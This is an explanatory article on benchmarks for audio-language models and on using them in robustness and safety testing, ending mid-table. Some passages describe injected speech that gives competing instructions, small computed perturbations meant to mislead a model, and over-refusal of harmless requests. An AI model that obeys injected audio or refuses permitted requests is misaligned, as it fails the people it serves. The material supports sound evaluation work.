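# Audio understanding benchmarks for large audio-language models and their use in safety evaluation

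## What audio-language models are and what their tests measure

A large audio-language model (LALM) is a language model that takes audio as well as text and can answer questions about the audio or respond to it. The audio can be speech, music or any other sound, and the response can be text or synthetic speech. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen-Omni series, Nvidia's Audio Flamingo and Google's Gemini. Companies build these models into voice assistants, accessibility tools and conversational agents.

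Researchers compare LALMs mainly with capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions about unaltered recordings. Other tests examine how a model holds a conversation, or whether it refuses a harmful spoken request. *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models* (Yang, Ho and Lee, 2025) sorts the tests it covers into four groups: basic auditory processing; knowledge and reasoning; dialogue; and fairness, safety and trustworthiness.

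### From waveform to answer

Large audio-language models usually have three parts, as Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*. An audio encoder turns the sound into a sequence of vectors, lists of numbers that summarise short stretches of it. An adapter (many papers call it a projector) converts those vectors into the form the language model uses to represent words. The language model then processes the converted audio together with the written question and generates a reply.

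The FireRed Team (2026), in *FireRedAudio*, gave the rate at every stage of a model built at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, so it is possible to follow a ten-second clip all the way through:

1. The recording is a list of air-pressure readings. At 16,000 readings a second, ten seconds make 160,000 numbers.
2. Signal-processing code turns the list into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. The bands follow the mel scale, which divides low pitches more finely than high ones, roughly as human hearing does. At 100 columns a second, the clip becomes 1,000 columns.
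3. The audio encoder, which the team started from the encoder of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, works through the spectrogram in windows of up to 30 seconds and puts out 50 vectors a second, or 500 for the clip.
4. The adapter compresses these to 12.5 a second. That leaves 125 vectors.
5. The language model, which has 9 billion parameters, takes the 125 vectors and the words of the question as one sequence and generates the answer piece by piece.

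Each of the 125 vectors covers 80 milliseconds of sound. Other models compress the audio more. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that computes a 128-band spectrogram from 25-millisecond windows spaced 10 milliseconds apart. Its encoder outputs one vector for every 160 milliseconds, so the same clip reaches the language model as about 63 vectors. A click or a clipped consonant is shorter than 160 milliseconds, so it affects the answer only if the encoder keeps some trace of it in a vector that also summarizes the surrounding sound.

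Some models depart from this design. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model that represents audio as discrete tokens. A codec replaces every 600 samples with one entry from a list of 4,096 codes, producing 40 codes a second, and the language model processes these codes exactly as it processes text. Mel-LLM, the model in *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026), has no pretrained encoder blocks and projects the spectrogram straight into the language model. How a model represents audio matters for safety testing. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* that continuous vectors keep more of a speaker's accent, emotion and style than discrete tokens do, which also gives the sound more ways to influence what the model does.

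### What a cascaded system throws away

The older way to make a language model respond to speech is a cascaded system, in which a speech recogniser transcribes the audio and a text-only language model processes the transcript. The transcript of "I'm fine" is the same whether the speaker is cheerful or in tears, and it omits who spoke and any siren in the background. A LALM receives all of this information, and Yang and colleagues consider that direct access its distinctive strength over a cascade.

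A model can encode how a sentence was spoken without using that information in its answers. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, used recordings of the same sentences spoken in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispered. They trained simple classifiers to recognise the style from a model's internal vectors, and tested them on speakers who were not in the training data. On vectors from the late layers of the audio encoder, the classifiers were right 82–85% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. The researchers then asked three LALMs to describe the tone in plain words. Qwen2-Audio was right 19.7% of the time, Chroma-4B 22.6% and Qwen2.5-Omni 53.7%. On whispered speech, Qwen2-Audio was right 1.2% of the time and Qwen2.5-Omni 93.9%, although their encoders are nearly identical. Some of the gap between the classifiers and the models' descriptions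 may come from the scoring, since the researchers had to sort free-text descriptions into seven categories and people don't usually call whispering a tone. But scoring alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference between the two Qwen models.

In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared open LALMs with cascades built from Whisper and the same language model each LALM used, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the handling of audio. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its cascade when classifying spoken news items by topic. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio differed more from its cascade. On recognising emotion in television dialogue, where direct access to the voice ought to help, the three open LALMs scored between 30.2% and 43.6%, against 51.8% for the best cascade. These models are small by 2026 standards,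 and later ones may do better. Still, a model's architecture is poor evidence that it uses tone of voice, and testing for that requires questions that a transcript cannot answer.

### One question from start to finish

In one item from MMAU, a widely used benchmark of 10,000 multiple-choice questions by Sakshi, Tyagi and colleagues (2024), the model receives a short recording and the instruction "Identify the total number of drum beats in the audio", with the options (A) 2, (B) 4, (C) 5 and (D) 3. Suppose the correct answer is B. The model might respond, "There are four beats, so B." A script extracts the choice from the response and compares it with the answer key, scoring 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average over all items.

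A model that picked at random would get about a quarter of such items right. This chance level is 1/K for an item with K options, averaged over the items. Sakshi and colleagues measured 25.92% for random guessing on their main test set. The best LALM in their 2024 comparison, Gemini Pro 1.5, scored 52.97%, about 27 points above random guessing.

In the same comparison, the base version of Qwen2-Audio scored 6.20%, far below chance, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 52.50%. A model that understood none of the audio could still score near chance by guessing, so the base version almost certainly failed to name an option in a form that the script could match.

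### Capability, robustness and safety

When someone asks a voice assistant for help with something dangerous, capability is whether the model understands what the caller wants. Robustness is whether it reaches the same result when a lorry drives past or a different person makes the request. Safety is whether it declines, however the request sounds. Luo and colleagues distinguish robustness, which concerns the stability of behaviour, from safety, which concerns whether the behaviour stays within acceptable policy.

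A model can have one of these three properties without the others. A model that helps with every harmful request, in every accent and at every noise level, is robust but unsafe. A weaker model may look safe in a noisy room only because it did not understand the request. A model that refuses everything will never give a harmful answer, but it will also refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. Safety tests therefore count harmful answers (as an attack success rate) separately from refusals of harmless requests.

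Refusals can distort even a plain capability score. In *AnchorPrompt*, Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni on SAKURA, a benchmark about animal sounds, emotions, speakers' gender and languages. The model answered 65.9% of the questions about clean recordings correctly and declined 16.2%, which were counted as wrong. Of the questions it did not decline, it got about 79% right. Whether 66% or 79% better describes what the model can do depends on which of the three questions the tester wanted to answer.

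Aloufi and colleagues also use the term "security" for resilience against deliberate interference with the audio. Such interference can make the model miscount the drum beats, which is a robustness failure, or help with a harmful request, which is a safety failure.

### Clean, altered and worst-case accuracy

Robustness needs its own measures. Let a benchmark have N items, each with a recording xᵢ, a question qᵢ with its options, and a correct answer yᵢ. Let f(x, q) be the model's answer, and assume the model always gives the same answer to the same input. The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

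Clean accuracy is the share of right answers on the recordings as published:

$$A_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i,q_i)=y_i]$$

Accuracy under manipulation applies one stated change t, such as a given level of noise, to every recording:

$$A_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f(t(x_i),q_i)=y_i]$$

Worst-case accuracy starts from a set T of allowed changes and gives credit for an item only if the model answers it correctly under every one of them:

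$$A_{\text{worst}}(T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{t\in T}\mathbf{1}[f(t(x_i),q_i)=y_i]$$

An invented case with four questions shows how far the last measure can sit from the other two.

| Question | As published | With noise | With echo | Right in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% |

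The model answers all three versions correctly for one question in four, although the three averages alone would suggest that noise and echo do no damage. Computing the last column requires item-by-item results, which published tables of averages do not contain.

If T includes the unaltered recording, worst-case accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because each item's minimum over T is at most its value for the unaltered recording, and averaging over items preserves that inequality. The same holds for every other member of T, so the lowest accuracy measured on any single member of T is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

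Clean accuracy sets no lower bound on worst-case accuracy. A program could recognise the exact published files, return the stored answers, and answer wrongly whenever a single audio sample differs. Its clean accuracy would be 100%, but its worst-case accuracy would be 0% if T contained one change that alters every file. Real models are not lookup tables, but the definition of clean accuracy does not rule out this kind of behaviour.

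A model that scores higher than another on clean recordings can score lower when the recordings are altered. In the SAKURA tests by Mousavi and colleagues, Audio Flamingo 3 beat Qwen2.5-Omni on clean recordings by 68.2% to 65.9%. When a synthetic voice inside the recording spoke a wrong option, Audio Flamingo 3 fell to 21.8% and Qwen2.5-Omni to 29.5%. Audio Flamingo 3's worst-case accuracy on this test is therefore at most 21.8% for any set of changes that includes those recordings. Billa found a similar reversal with background chatter when models judged whether spoken film reviews were positive or negative. Gemini 2.0 Flash led a Whisper cascade by 2.0 points on clean speech and trailed it by 5.6 points in the loudest chatter.

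### Four kinds of acoustic manipulation

A worst-case figure means little unless the tester specifies what T contains. An acoustic manipulation is an accidental or deliberate change to the sound that leaves the correct answer or refusal unchanged. These manipulations can be sorted into four kinds.

**Recording conditions** include background noise, echo, gaps and compression. Testers state the level of noise as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the power of the wanted sound with the power of the noise on a logarithmic scale:

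$$\text{SNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}\ \text{dB}$$

If the speech in a file has an average power of 0.02 and the noise 0.002, the ratio is 10, its logarithm is 1, and the SNR is 10 dB. To bring the same file to 0 dB, where both are equally powerful, the tester multiplies the noise power by ten, which means multiplying each noise sample by about 3.16. The SNR doesn't specify the type of noise. Mousavi and colleagues added a steady hiss and Billa added many people talking at once, so 0 dB is a different test in each study. The protocol in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), a study of speech recognisers, also keeps each altered clip at its original length and overall energy, so that a change in the result can't be due to either.

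With enough noise, a recording no longer contains the answer. At a signal-to-noise ratio of −20 dB, the noise has a hundred times the power of the signal, and Mousavi and colleagues treat "cannot determine" as the right response. A change that severe tests whether a model responds that it lacks evidence, so it does not belong in T.

**Speaker and delivery** covers accent, gender, emotion and speaking style, while the words stay the same. In their fairness tests, Aloufi and colleagues rendered each prompt in 48 such variants. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), agreement between a model's answers across accents and genders was between 0.4 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Shuffling the written options changed the models' answers more than changing the speaker did. Here too, what T may contain depends on the question, because replacing a happy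 voice with a sad one is fair when the question is about geography but not when it is about mood.

**Injected speech** is an extra voice that states a wrong answer or gives a competing instruction. Although it was never more powerful than the original sound, the added voice made Audio Flamingo 3 lose more than two thirds of its right answers. Mousavi and colleagues used injected speech only on SAKURA, where most questions ask the model to identify something. On benchmarks that require reasoning about what people in the clip say, an added word could change the right answer.

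**Small changes computed to mislead the model** differ from the rest because an algorithm searches for them. It looks for an alteration, often too slight for a listener to notice, that changes the output of one particular model. A fixed set of recordings can't replace this search, since a change that misleads one model may not affect another. Each successful search lowers the measured worst-case accuracy, but a search may fail only because the algorithm was weak or stopped too soon, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower than the reported figure.

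## Choosing a benchmark

To test how a model copes with altered sound, a tester first has to choose a set of questions to ask about that sound. Researchers usually rank LALMs on one of three benchmarks, all of which mix speech, environmental sound and music. MMAU, the oldest, appeared in 2024. *MMAR* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller set of questions that take several steps of reasoning. *MMAU-Pro* (Kumar, Sedláček and colleagues, 2025) adds recordings of up to ten minutes, questions about more than one clip, and questions about where a sound comes from.

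| | MMAU | MMAR | MMAU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5,305 |
| Average length of audio | 10 seconds | about 20 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Source of the audio | 13 existing collections | internet videos | mostly new recordings "from the wild" |
| Answer format | multiple choice | multiple choice, usually four options | multiple choice with up to ten options, open-ended answers, checkable instructions |
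| Random guessing | 26% | 29% | 23% |
| Human accuracy | 82%, on 1,000 of the questions | none in the main results | 78% |

### MMAU

MMAU's questions cover 27 skills, which Sakshi and colleagues divide into information extraction (3,499 questions) and reasoning (6,501). An information-extraction question requires close listening and sometimes outside knowledge. A reasoning question adds a further step, such as working out which speaker plays which role in a conversation. The team built the set in seven steps:

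1. They gathered 13 existing audio collections, preferring real recordings to synthetic ones.
2. With the help of domain experts, they cut a list of 90 possible tasks to 27.
3. Experts wrote a question and an answer for each clip.
4. A separate group of experts threw out ambiguous or overly complex questions and poor recordings.
5. GPT-4 wrote additional answer options to make the questions harder.
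6. Experts and authors labelled each question with its task and the skills it needs.
7. The team picked the final 10,000 questions and set 1,000 of them aside as a smaller set called test-mini.

Building a benchmark from existing collections saves a great deal of work, but Ma and colleagues point out that a model may have trained on the same recordings. Using a language model to write the wrong options has also drawn criticism. For MMAU-Pro, Kumar and colleagues, some of whom had worked on MMAU, had people write the wrong options instead, because they wanted options that a model couldn't easily eliminate without listening.

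Sakshi and colleagues publish the 9,000 main test questions without their answers, and developers submit predictions to an online scoring service. Testers who plan to alter the audio need item-by-item results to calculate worst-case accuracy, and they can get these only for the 1,000 test-mini questions.

The human baseline also comes from test-mini, where people answered 82.23% of the questions correctly (86.31% for sound, 82.17% for speech and 78.22% for music). Gemini Pro 1.5, the best LALM at the time, scored 54.90% on the same questions, about 27 points lower.

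The MMAU paper sorts 500 answers from each of two models by type of error. Perception accounted for 64% of Gemini Pro 1.5's errors and reasoning for 11%. For the instruction-following version of Qwen2-Audio, the shares were 55% and 18%. Low scores in 2024 therefore mostly reflected failures to perceive the audio correctly, although the paper presents MMAU as a test of expert-level reasoning.

Experts also labelled each question easy, medium or hard, but these labels predicted model performance poorly. Gemini Pro 1.5 scored 39.60% on easy questions, 43.82% on medium ones and 36.03% on hard ones. (All three scores are below the model's overall score, which is impossible if they are parts of the same average, so they are useful mainly for showing that performance varied little with difficulty.) The type of skill tested made more difference. At every difficulty level, the model did well at analysing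 stress patterns in speech and badly at working out the order and timing of events.

Anyone quoting an MMAU score should also name the version. In May 2025 the MMAU team released v05.15.25, a revision that changed about 25% of the questions and answers and about 5% of the audio files. They ask developers to cite that version and keep separate results for the old one. The size of the revision suggests that many of the original questions were unclear or had the wrong answer, so scores from the two versions shouldn't be ranked together.

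### MMAR

MMAR is a tenth of MMAU's size, but more work went into each question. The team brainstormed with expert annotators, then used a language model to help sort the ideas into a scheme of tasks. Annotators searched the internet for videos that fitted the scheme and wrote a question, an answer and an explanation of the reasoning for each one. The team then cut the clips, while a language model polished the explanations and wrote the wrong options. Finally, different people corrected and reviewed each question, and the team discarded any that failed more than two rounds of inspection.

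The annotators' instructions ruled out questions that can be answered without the audio, such as "What animal barks?" Each question had to rely on at least two clues, one of them from the audio, and a transcript or simple description of the sound was not supposed to be enough to answer it.

The questions fall into four layers:

- The signal layer is about physical properties of the sound. In one clip someone twangs a metal ruler over the edge of a table several times, and the model has to say on which attempt the overhang was longest. A longer overhang vibrates more slowly, so the lowest note gives the answer.
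- The perception layer is about recognising and organising what is audible. A knife chops a potato eight times, and the model has to say how many pieces there are. (Nine.)
- The semantic layer is about meaning. A character says that his new tyres make him faster, and the model has to work out his name from a greeting earlier in the clip.
- The cultural layer draws on specialised or social knowledge, such as how many different Mandarin tones a speaker uses across six syllables.

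One question shows how many separate abilities a single mark can depend on. The model hears an object fall down a well and has to estimate the depth. Eight seconds pass before the splash reaches the listener. That time is the sum of the fall, *T*₁, and the sound's journey back up, *T*₂, and both depend on the depth *H*:

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}gT_1^2 = v_sT_2,\qquad T_1+T_2=8\ \text{s}$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *v*ₛ is the speed of sound. Solving this gives roughly 260 metres, so the right option is 200–300 metres. A model that hears six seconds instead of eight gets about 150 metres. A model that hears the time correctly but forgets that sound takes time to travel gets 314 metres. Each mistake lands in a different wrong option, but the benchmark score is zero in both cases. Someone who wants to know why the model failed has to read its reasoning.

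Ma and colleagues classified 100 wrong answers from the model Audio-Reasoner by cause. They attributed 37% to perception, 20% to reasoning and 9% to missing knowledge. The remaining 34% fell outside these categories, including 15% where the model reasoned its way to the right answer but picked a different option, and 12% where it repeated itself without reaching a conclusion.

The three models that the team compared layer by layer were most accurate on semantic questions and least accurate on signal questions, even though random guessing works best on the signal layer. The team suspects that models have had far more training on spoken language than on the physical properties of sound. This is a good reason for a study of acoustic manipulation to report the layers separately, because a model can get a respectable average score by relying on the words in the clips.

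Some of the finer breakdowns are too small to use. MMAR divides its clips into seven types, and scores for clips that mix environmental sound with music move in steps of 9.09 points, so there are only 11 such questions. Some of MMAR's official answers are also debatable. One question is which of four piano passages is "the best". The official answer is the most technically demanding passage, but many musicians would disagree with that criterion.

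The paper's claim that newly collected audio rules out leakage into training data seems too strong. The questions were new in 2025, but the videos were already online, so a developer that trained on internet video may have used some of the same recordings. The questions are now public too, so later models could have been trained on both the questions and the recordings.

### MMAU-Pro

MMAU-Pro is the broadest of the three. Its 5,305 questions cover 49 skills, and more than 25 people worked on it. Experts among the paper's authors wrote the questions, and a second expert checked each one. Nearly all the recordings are new to benchmarks, with at least two exceptions: the spatial questions reuse the EasyCom dataset, and the instruction-following questions add synthetic spoken instructions to clips from MMAU.

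Three parts of the benchmark have no counterpart in MMAU or MMAR. The first has more than 1,600 items with recordings of three to ten minutes, in which a model may have to find one brief event or follow a story. The second has 325 questions about the direction of a sound or the character of a room, and uses binaural recordings, which keep separate signals for the left and right ears. In the third, the model must compare clips, with 430 questions that use two clips and 26 that use three.

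Models did very badly on the last two. People answered 88.2% of the spatial questions correctly, compared with 36.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 21.2% for random guessing. On questions with several clips, people scored 79.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 21.2%, which is worse than guessing. Many models cannot take more than one recording at a time, so the team joined the clips with two seconds of silence between them and explained this in the prompt. A low score may partly reflect that workaround.

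The small categories in MMAU-Pro require the same caution as those in MMAR. To test whether models keep their text skills when questions are spoken, Kumar and colleagues gave 94 spoken science and mathematics questions to Audio Flamingo 3 and the written versions to the text model it was built on. The text model scored 36.17% and Audio Flamingo 3 scored 31.91%, a difference of four questions. The gap may reflect a real loss of ability, but four questions are too few to establish that. The music section covers eight cultural regions, but 901 of its items are Western and 496 Chinese, while only 11 are Latin American and 7 Middle Eastern. The result for Indian music is more reliable because it is based on 112 items. Five models averaged 39.4% on those items, compared with 57.7% on Western music.

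More answer options make guessing less useful. On a set of 177 questions, going from three options to ten lowered Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy from 51.4% to 37.8% and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's from 43.5% to 38.9%. Audio Flamingo 3 was clearly better than Qwen with three options but slightly worse with ten.

The three benchmarks also differ in how well a model can score from a written description of the audio. On MMAU's main test, GPT-4o working from detailed captions scored 58.74%, almost six points above Gemini Pro 1.5. On MMAR, the best caption-based system used DeepSeek-R1 and scored 55.5%, ten points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash. On MMAU-Pro, GPT-4o with captions and transcripts scored 35.3%, 24 points behind Gemini 2.5 Flash. The exact gaps mean little because the teams used different captioning models and competitors, but the pattern still suggests that MMAU-Pro depends more on details that captions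 leave out. The teams separately tested whether models use the sound by replacing the audio with noise or removing it.

### Why MMAU-Pro has two headline scores

MMAU-Pro (Kumar et al.), published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, reports different results on the proceedings site's abstract page and in the PDF. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score is 57.33% on the abstract page and 59.2% in the PDF, and Audio Flamingo 3's is 45.9% on the abstract page and 51.7% in the PDF.

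The likely explanation is that these are two ways of averaging the same results. The paper lists scores in twelve categories. If every category counts equally, the average is

$$\bar A_{\text{equal}}=\frac{1}{12}\sum_{c=1}^{12}A_c$$

where *A*꜀ is the accuracy in category *c*. This works out at 57.30% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 45.95% for Audio Flamingo 3, which fits the abstract page for both models. The preprint describes the higher figures as weighted averages, in which a large category counts for more than a small one.

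The PDF's weighted figures cannot be reproduced exactly. Using the published category sizes as weights gives 58.7% and 52.5%, which are close. Those sizes add up to 6,111, but the benchmark has 5,305 questions, so some questions probably belong to more than one category.

The weighted average is a better summary than an average that counts every category equally, because one category, for clips that combine sound, speech and music, has only seven questions. With equal weighting, a single question in that category moves the overall score by 1.2 points. The choice of average can also change how models compare. Audio Flamingo 3 leads GPT-4o-mini Audio by 3.4 points on the weighted average, but by less than 0.1 when the categories count equally.

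A comparison between human and model scores has to use the same kind of average for both. The weighted human score is 77.9%, about 19 points above Gemini 2.5 Flash. When all categories count equally, people score around 81% or 82% and the gap grows to about 24 points. This human figure is approximate because the preprint lists the human score on voice questions as 68.4% and the published paper lists it as 78.4%. Comparing the abstract page's 57.33% with the paper's 77.9% would mix the two averaging methods.

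### The newest scores, and how much room is left

The highest recent scores come from Wizwand, a website that collects results from papers, so anyone basing a decision on one of these scores should check the original paper. Wizwand's *Multimodal Audio Understanding on MMAU v05.15.25 (test)* covers the revised MMAU, and its *audio reasoning* page lists the leaders on several benchmarks.

| Benchmark and split | System | Score | Human accuracy |
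|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU, main test, v05.15.25 | AF-Next-Captioner, April 2026 | 75.76% | 82.23%, on the original test-mini |
| MMAU, test-mini, version not stated | Omni-R1 | 77.7% | 82.23%, on the original test-mini |
| MMAR, agent results | best listed agent | 77.4% | none in the main results |
| MMAU-Pro | AudioToolAgent | 61.9% | 77.9% |

The best score on the revised main MMAU test is about six points below the human score. Two other versions of the top-scoring system scored 75.01% and 74.2%, and Audio Flamingo 3 scored 72.42%. The human score comes from the original questions, a quarter of which the authors later changed, and people might well do better on the clearer wording. Even so, MMAU has become a weak way to separate the strongest models. It is still useful for manipulation tests, because a model that scores high on unmanipulated inputs has more correct answers that manipulation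 could turn wrong.

Scores on MMAR have risen quickly. In 2025, Ma and colleagues found that none of the open models they classed as LALMs did significantly better than guessing. Qwen2.5-Omni, which they grouped separately because it handles several kinds of input and output, scored 56.7%, and the best closed model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 65.6%. *EChO-Agent* (2026) reports 68.7% for the open model Qwen3-Omni-Instruct, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has reached 74.7%. Without a human score for comparison, it is hard to tell whether 77% is close to the ceiling. Some questions need specialist training, so an ordinary listener would presumably miss a fair number, while a panel of experts might answer nearly all of them correctly.

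The top MMAR scores belong to agents, which are systems that call several models and tools before answering. EChO-Agent raised Qwen3-Omni-Instruct's accuracy from 68.7% to 71.0% by collecting evidence from the clip and checking it against the answer. *Multi-Source Evidence Fusion for Audio Question Answering* (2026) uses a separate language model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, for the reasoning. An agent's score measures the whole system, so it is weak evidence of how well the audio model inside would do alone. *The Interspeech 2026 Audio Reasoning Challenge* (2026) reports a different MMAR score, which measures the quality of the reasoning and is not comparable with accuracy. On that score, the best agent reached 69.83% and the best single model 65.29%.

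MMAR's sample of 1,000 questions also limits how small a difference it can detect. If the questions are a random sample of those that could have been written for the benchmark, a score of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 points. EChO-Agent answers 23 more questions correctly than its base model. At the same 70% score, the margin for the 9,000 questions in MMAU's main test is about 0.9 points.

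MMAU-Pro has the most room for improvement, with 16 points between people and the best listed system, AudioToolAgent, which scores 61.9%. AudioToolAgent's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash is uncertain, because the 61.9% could be either of two kinds of average, and these differ by almost two points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The published gap probably overstates how far the best current models are behind people, because Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model and Google has since released Gemini 3.1 Pro.

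### Narrower and older benchmarks

A general benchmark spreads its questions thinly. If the tester has one ability in mind, a narrower set may have more questions about it.

Three collections cover a wide range of ordinary audio tasks. AIR-Bench has about 19,000 items on speech, sound and music. Ma and colleagues object that its mixed audio was made by combining separate clips and that a language model wrote its reasoning questions. AudioBench brings together 26 datasets across eight tasks, with more than 100,000 items. Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2 has 180 tasks, each given to the model as an instruction. These collections suit a developer who wants to find out which basic skills a model lacks. They are less demanding as tests of reasoning. Experts recruited by Sakshi and colleagues rated the difficulty of AIR-Bench at 2.5 out of 5, AudioBench at 3.5 and MMAU at 4.5. Because the MMAU team organised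 the ratings, they may overstate the gap.

MMSU covers speech, with 5,000 questions about 47 skills and clips that average seven seconds. VoiceBench, a benchmark for voice assistants, includes a subset that is also called MMSU but consists of general-knowledge questions read aloud, so a score labelled "MMSU" could refer to either.

SAKURA, which Mousavi and colleagues used for their injected-speech tests, helps testers find where an answer goes wrong. One question asks the model to identify something in the clip, such as an animal, and a related question requires a fact about it. If the model identifies the animal but gets the related question wrong, the error came after recognition. MMAU rarely lets testers separate recognition errors from later ones.

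BLAB is for very long audio. Its recordings average 51 minutes, while MMAU-Pro's are at most ten minutes long. Audio MultiChallenge, from the data company Scale AI, tests spoken conversations over several turns, including whether a model remembers earlier instructions and handles speakers correcting themselves. Each of its 452 conversations has its own criteria for judging the reply.

### Altered audio and harmful requests

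VoiceBench includes spoken harmful requests and versions of its prompts that vary the speaker and the surroundings. MMAU, MMAR and MMAU-Pro have no set of harmful requests, and their standard scores don't involve repeating questions with altered sound. A few MMAR clips have unusual edits, such as reversed audio, but those edits are part of the question. A tester who starts from one of these three will usually have to make the altered recordings.

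Some questions are unsuitable for manipulation tests. MMAR's signal layer includes questions about distortion and reverberation, and one MMAU-Pro item plays two recordings and asks which effect would turn the first into the second (reverb). Adding echo to clips like these can change the correct answer, so a drop in accuracy would not be evidence of poor robustness. Mixing the left and right channels into one causes a similar problem for spatial questions, because it removes the information the model needs. Before running a manipulation test, testers have to remove questions whose answers depend on whatever the manipulation changes.

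| What the tester wants to know | Benchmark to start with | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model answer varied questions about short clips? | MMAU | Name the version and split. The top scores are close to the human figure. |
| Can it combine several clues in one clip? | MMAR | Report the four layers separately and ignore the smallest categories. |
| Can it follow recordings of several minutes? | MMAU-Pro, or BLAB for recordings of around an hour | Check how much audio the model accepts. |
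| Can it locate sounds or compare clips? | MMAU-Pro | Keep both stereo channels. Say how the model received multiple clips. |
| Which basic audio skills does it lack? | AudioBench, AIR-Bench or Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2 | Look at each task, since the overall average hides the gaps. |
| Does it understand speech beyond the transcript? | MMSU | Don't confuse it with the VoiceBench subset of the same name. |
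| Does it fail at hearing or at the next step? | SAKURA | It covers only animals, emotions, speakers' gender and languages. |
| Can it hold a spoken conversation? | Audio MultiChallenge | The score depends on judgements about each reply. |
| Does a voice assistant cope with different speakers and noise, and refuse harmful requests? | VoiceBench | Report ordinary answers and refusals separately. |
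| How much accuracy does a particular alteration cost? | MMAU test-mini or MMAR, with altered copies of the clips | Remove questions whose correct answer changes with the sound. |

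## Running the test and scoring the answers

After choosing a benchmark, a tester has to decide how to ask the questions and how to interpret the replies. These choices can change a score by more than the gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard, so it is best to make them before seeing any results.

### Settings to fix before the run

Testers who need the answers to MMAU's questions have to use the test-mini split, but Sakshi and colleagues intended those 1,000 questions for tuning. If a tester tries five prompts on test-mini and reports the best score, that score partly reflects luck. The MMAU team's own comparison has this weakness because they tried several prompts on every model and published the best results. It is safer to choose a prompt using other questions and then keep it fixed.

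The next setting is the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token (a short piece of text) in its reply. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, which is known as greedy decoding. *AHELM* (2025), a broad comparison of audio-language models, used temperature 0, one attempt per question and a limit of 200 tokens per reply. That limit is more than enough for a multiple-choice answer, but it would cut off a model that reasons at length first. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much models can answer without sound, used greedy decoding for every model except the reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni, which ran at its recommended temperature of 0.6.

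The tester also has to fix the order of the answer options and save the order each model received. Even then, small differences from published scores are normal. In *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation*, López, Kesiraju and Luque (2025) came within about two points of earlier results and suspected that decoding settings or software versions explained the remaining difference.

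### Extracting the answer

If a model answers the drum-beat question with "There are four beats, so B," a script that searches for the option's text, "4", finds nothing, because the model wrote the number as a word. A script that searches for the first capital letter standing alone finds B, but it would also find A in "A drum plays four beats," where "A" is just an article.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) extract answers in three stages. Their script checks whether the reply exactly matches an option, then whether it contains an option's text, and then whether it contains a letter that the script can convert to an option. Asking for a fixed format helps, but models don't always comply. López and colleagues asked for the letter in brackets followed by the option's text, but Kimi-Audio returned only the letter.

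To test string matching, Foo and colleagues had people grade 185 replies from MMAU and MMAR whose scores depended on formatting. An LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) agreed with the people in 97.2% of cases. The benchmarks' string-matching scripts agreed in only 26.0%, mostly because they reject wordy correct answers.

The team chose these replies for being difficult, so the result doesn't mean that string matching gets three quarters of a benchmark wrong. The effect on a whole score depends on how common such replies are. If 50 replies in 1,000 were of this kind, a script with 26% agreement would misread 37 of them. The score would be 3.7 points too low if all 37 were right answers marked wrong. A model that gives long replies would lose more points than one that gives short ones.

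Foo and colleagues therefore use a pattern-matching script first and send a reply to a judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku at temperature 0, only when the script fails to find an answer. This keeps the number of judge calls low and seems a sensible default for multiple-choice tests. The judge also matters for tests with altered audio, because if noise makes a model's replies longer and vaguer, a strict script alone will record a formatting problem as a loss of accuracy. Keeping the raw replies and reporting how many contained no readable answer lets others check for this.

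### Judging open answers

Open answers are harder to score than multiple-choice replies because the judge has to decide how good the answer is, not just which option the model picked. In *AHELM*, GPT-4o compared each open answer with a reference text and scored it from 1 to 5. Four people then scored a random sample of 197 answers on the same scale, with one person per answer. GPT-4o's score matched the person's exactly in 50.8% of cases and was within one point in 83.8%.

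The published counts show where the disagreements lie:

| Judge's score | Answers | Person gave the same | Person gave more | Person gave less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 33 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 37 | 17 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 50 | 8 | 34 | 8 |
| 4 | 38 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| 5 | 33 | 29 | 0 | 4 |

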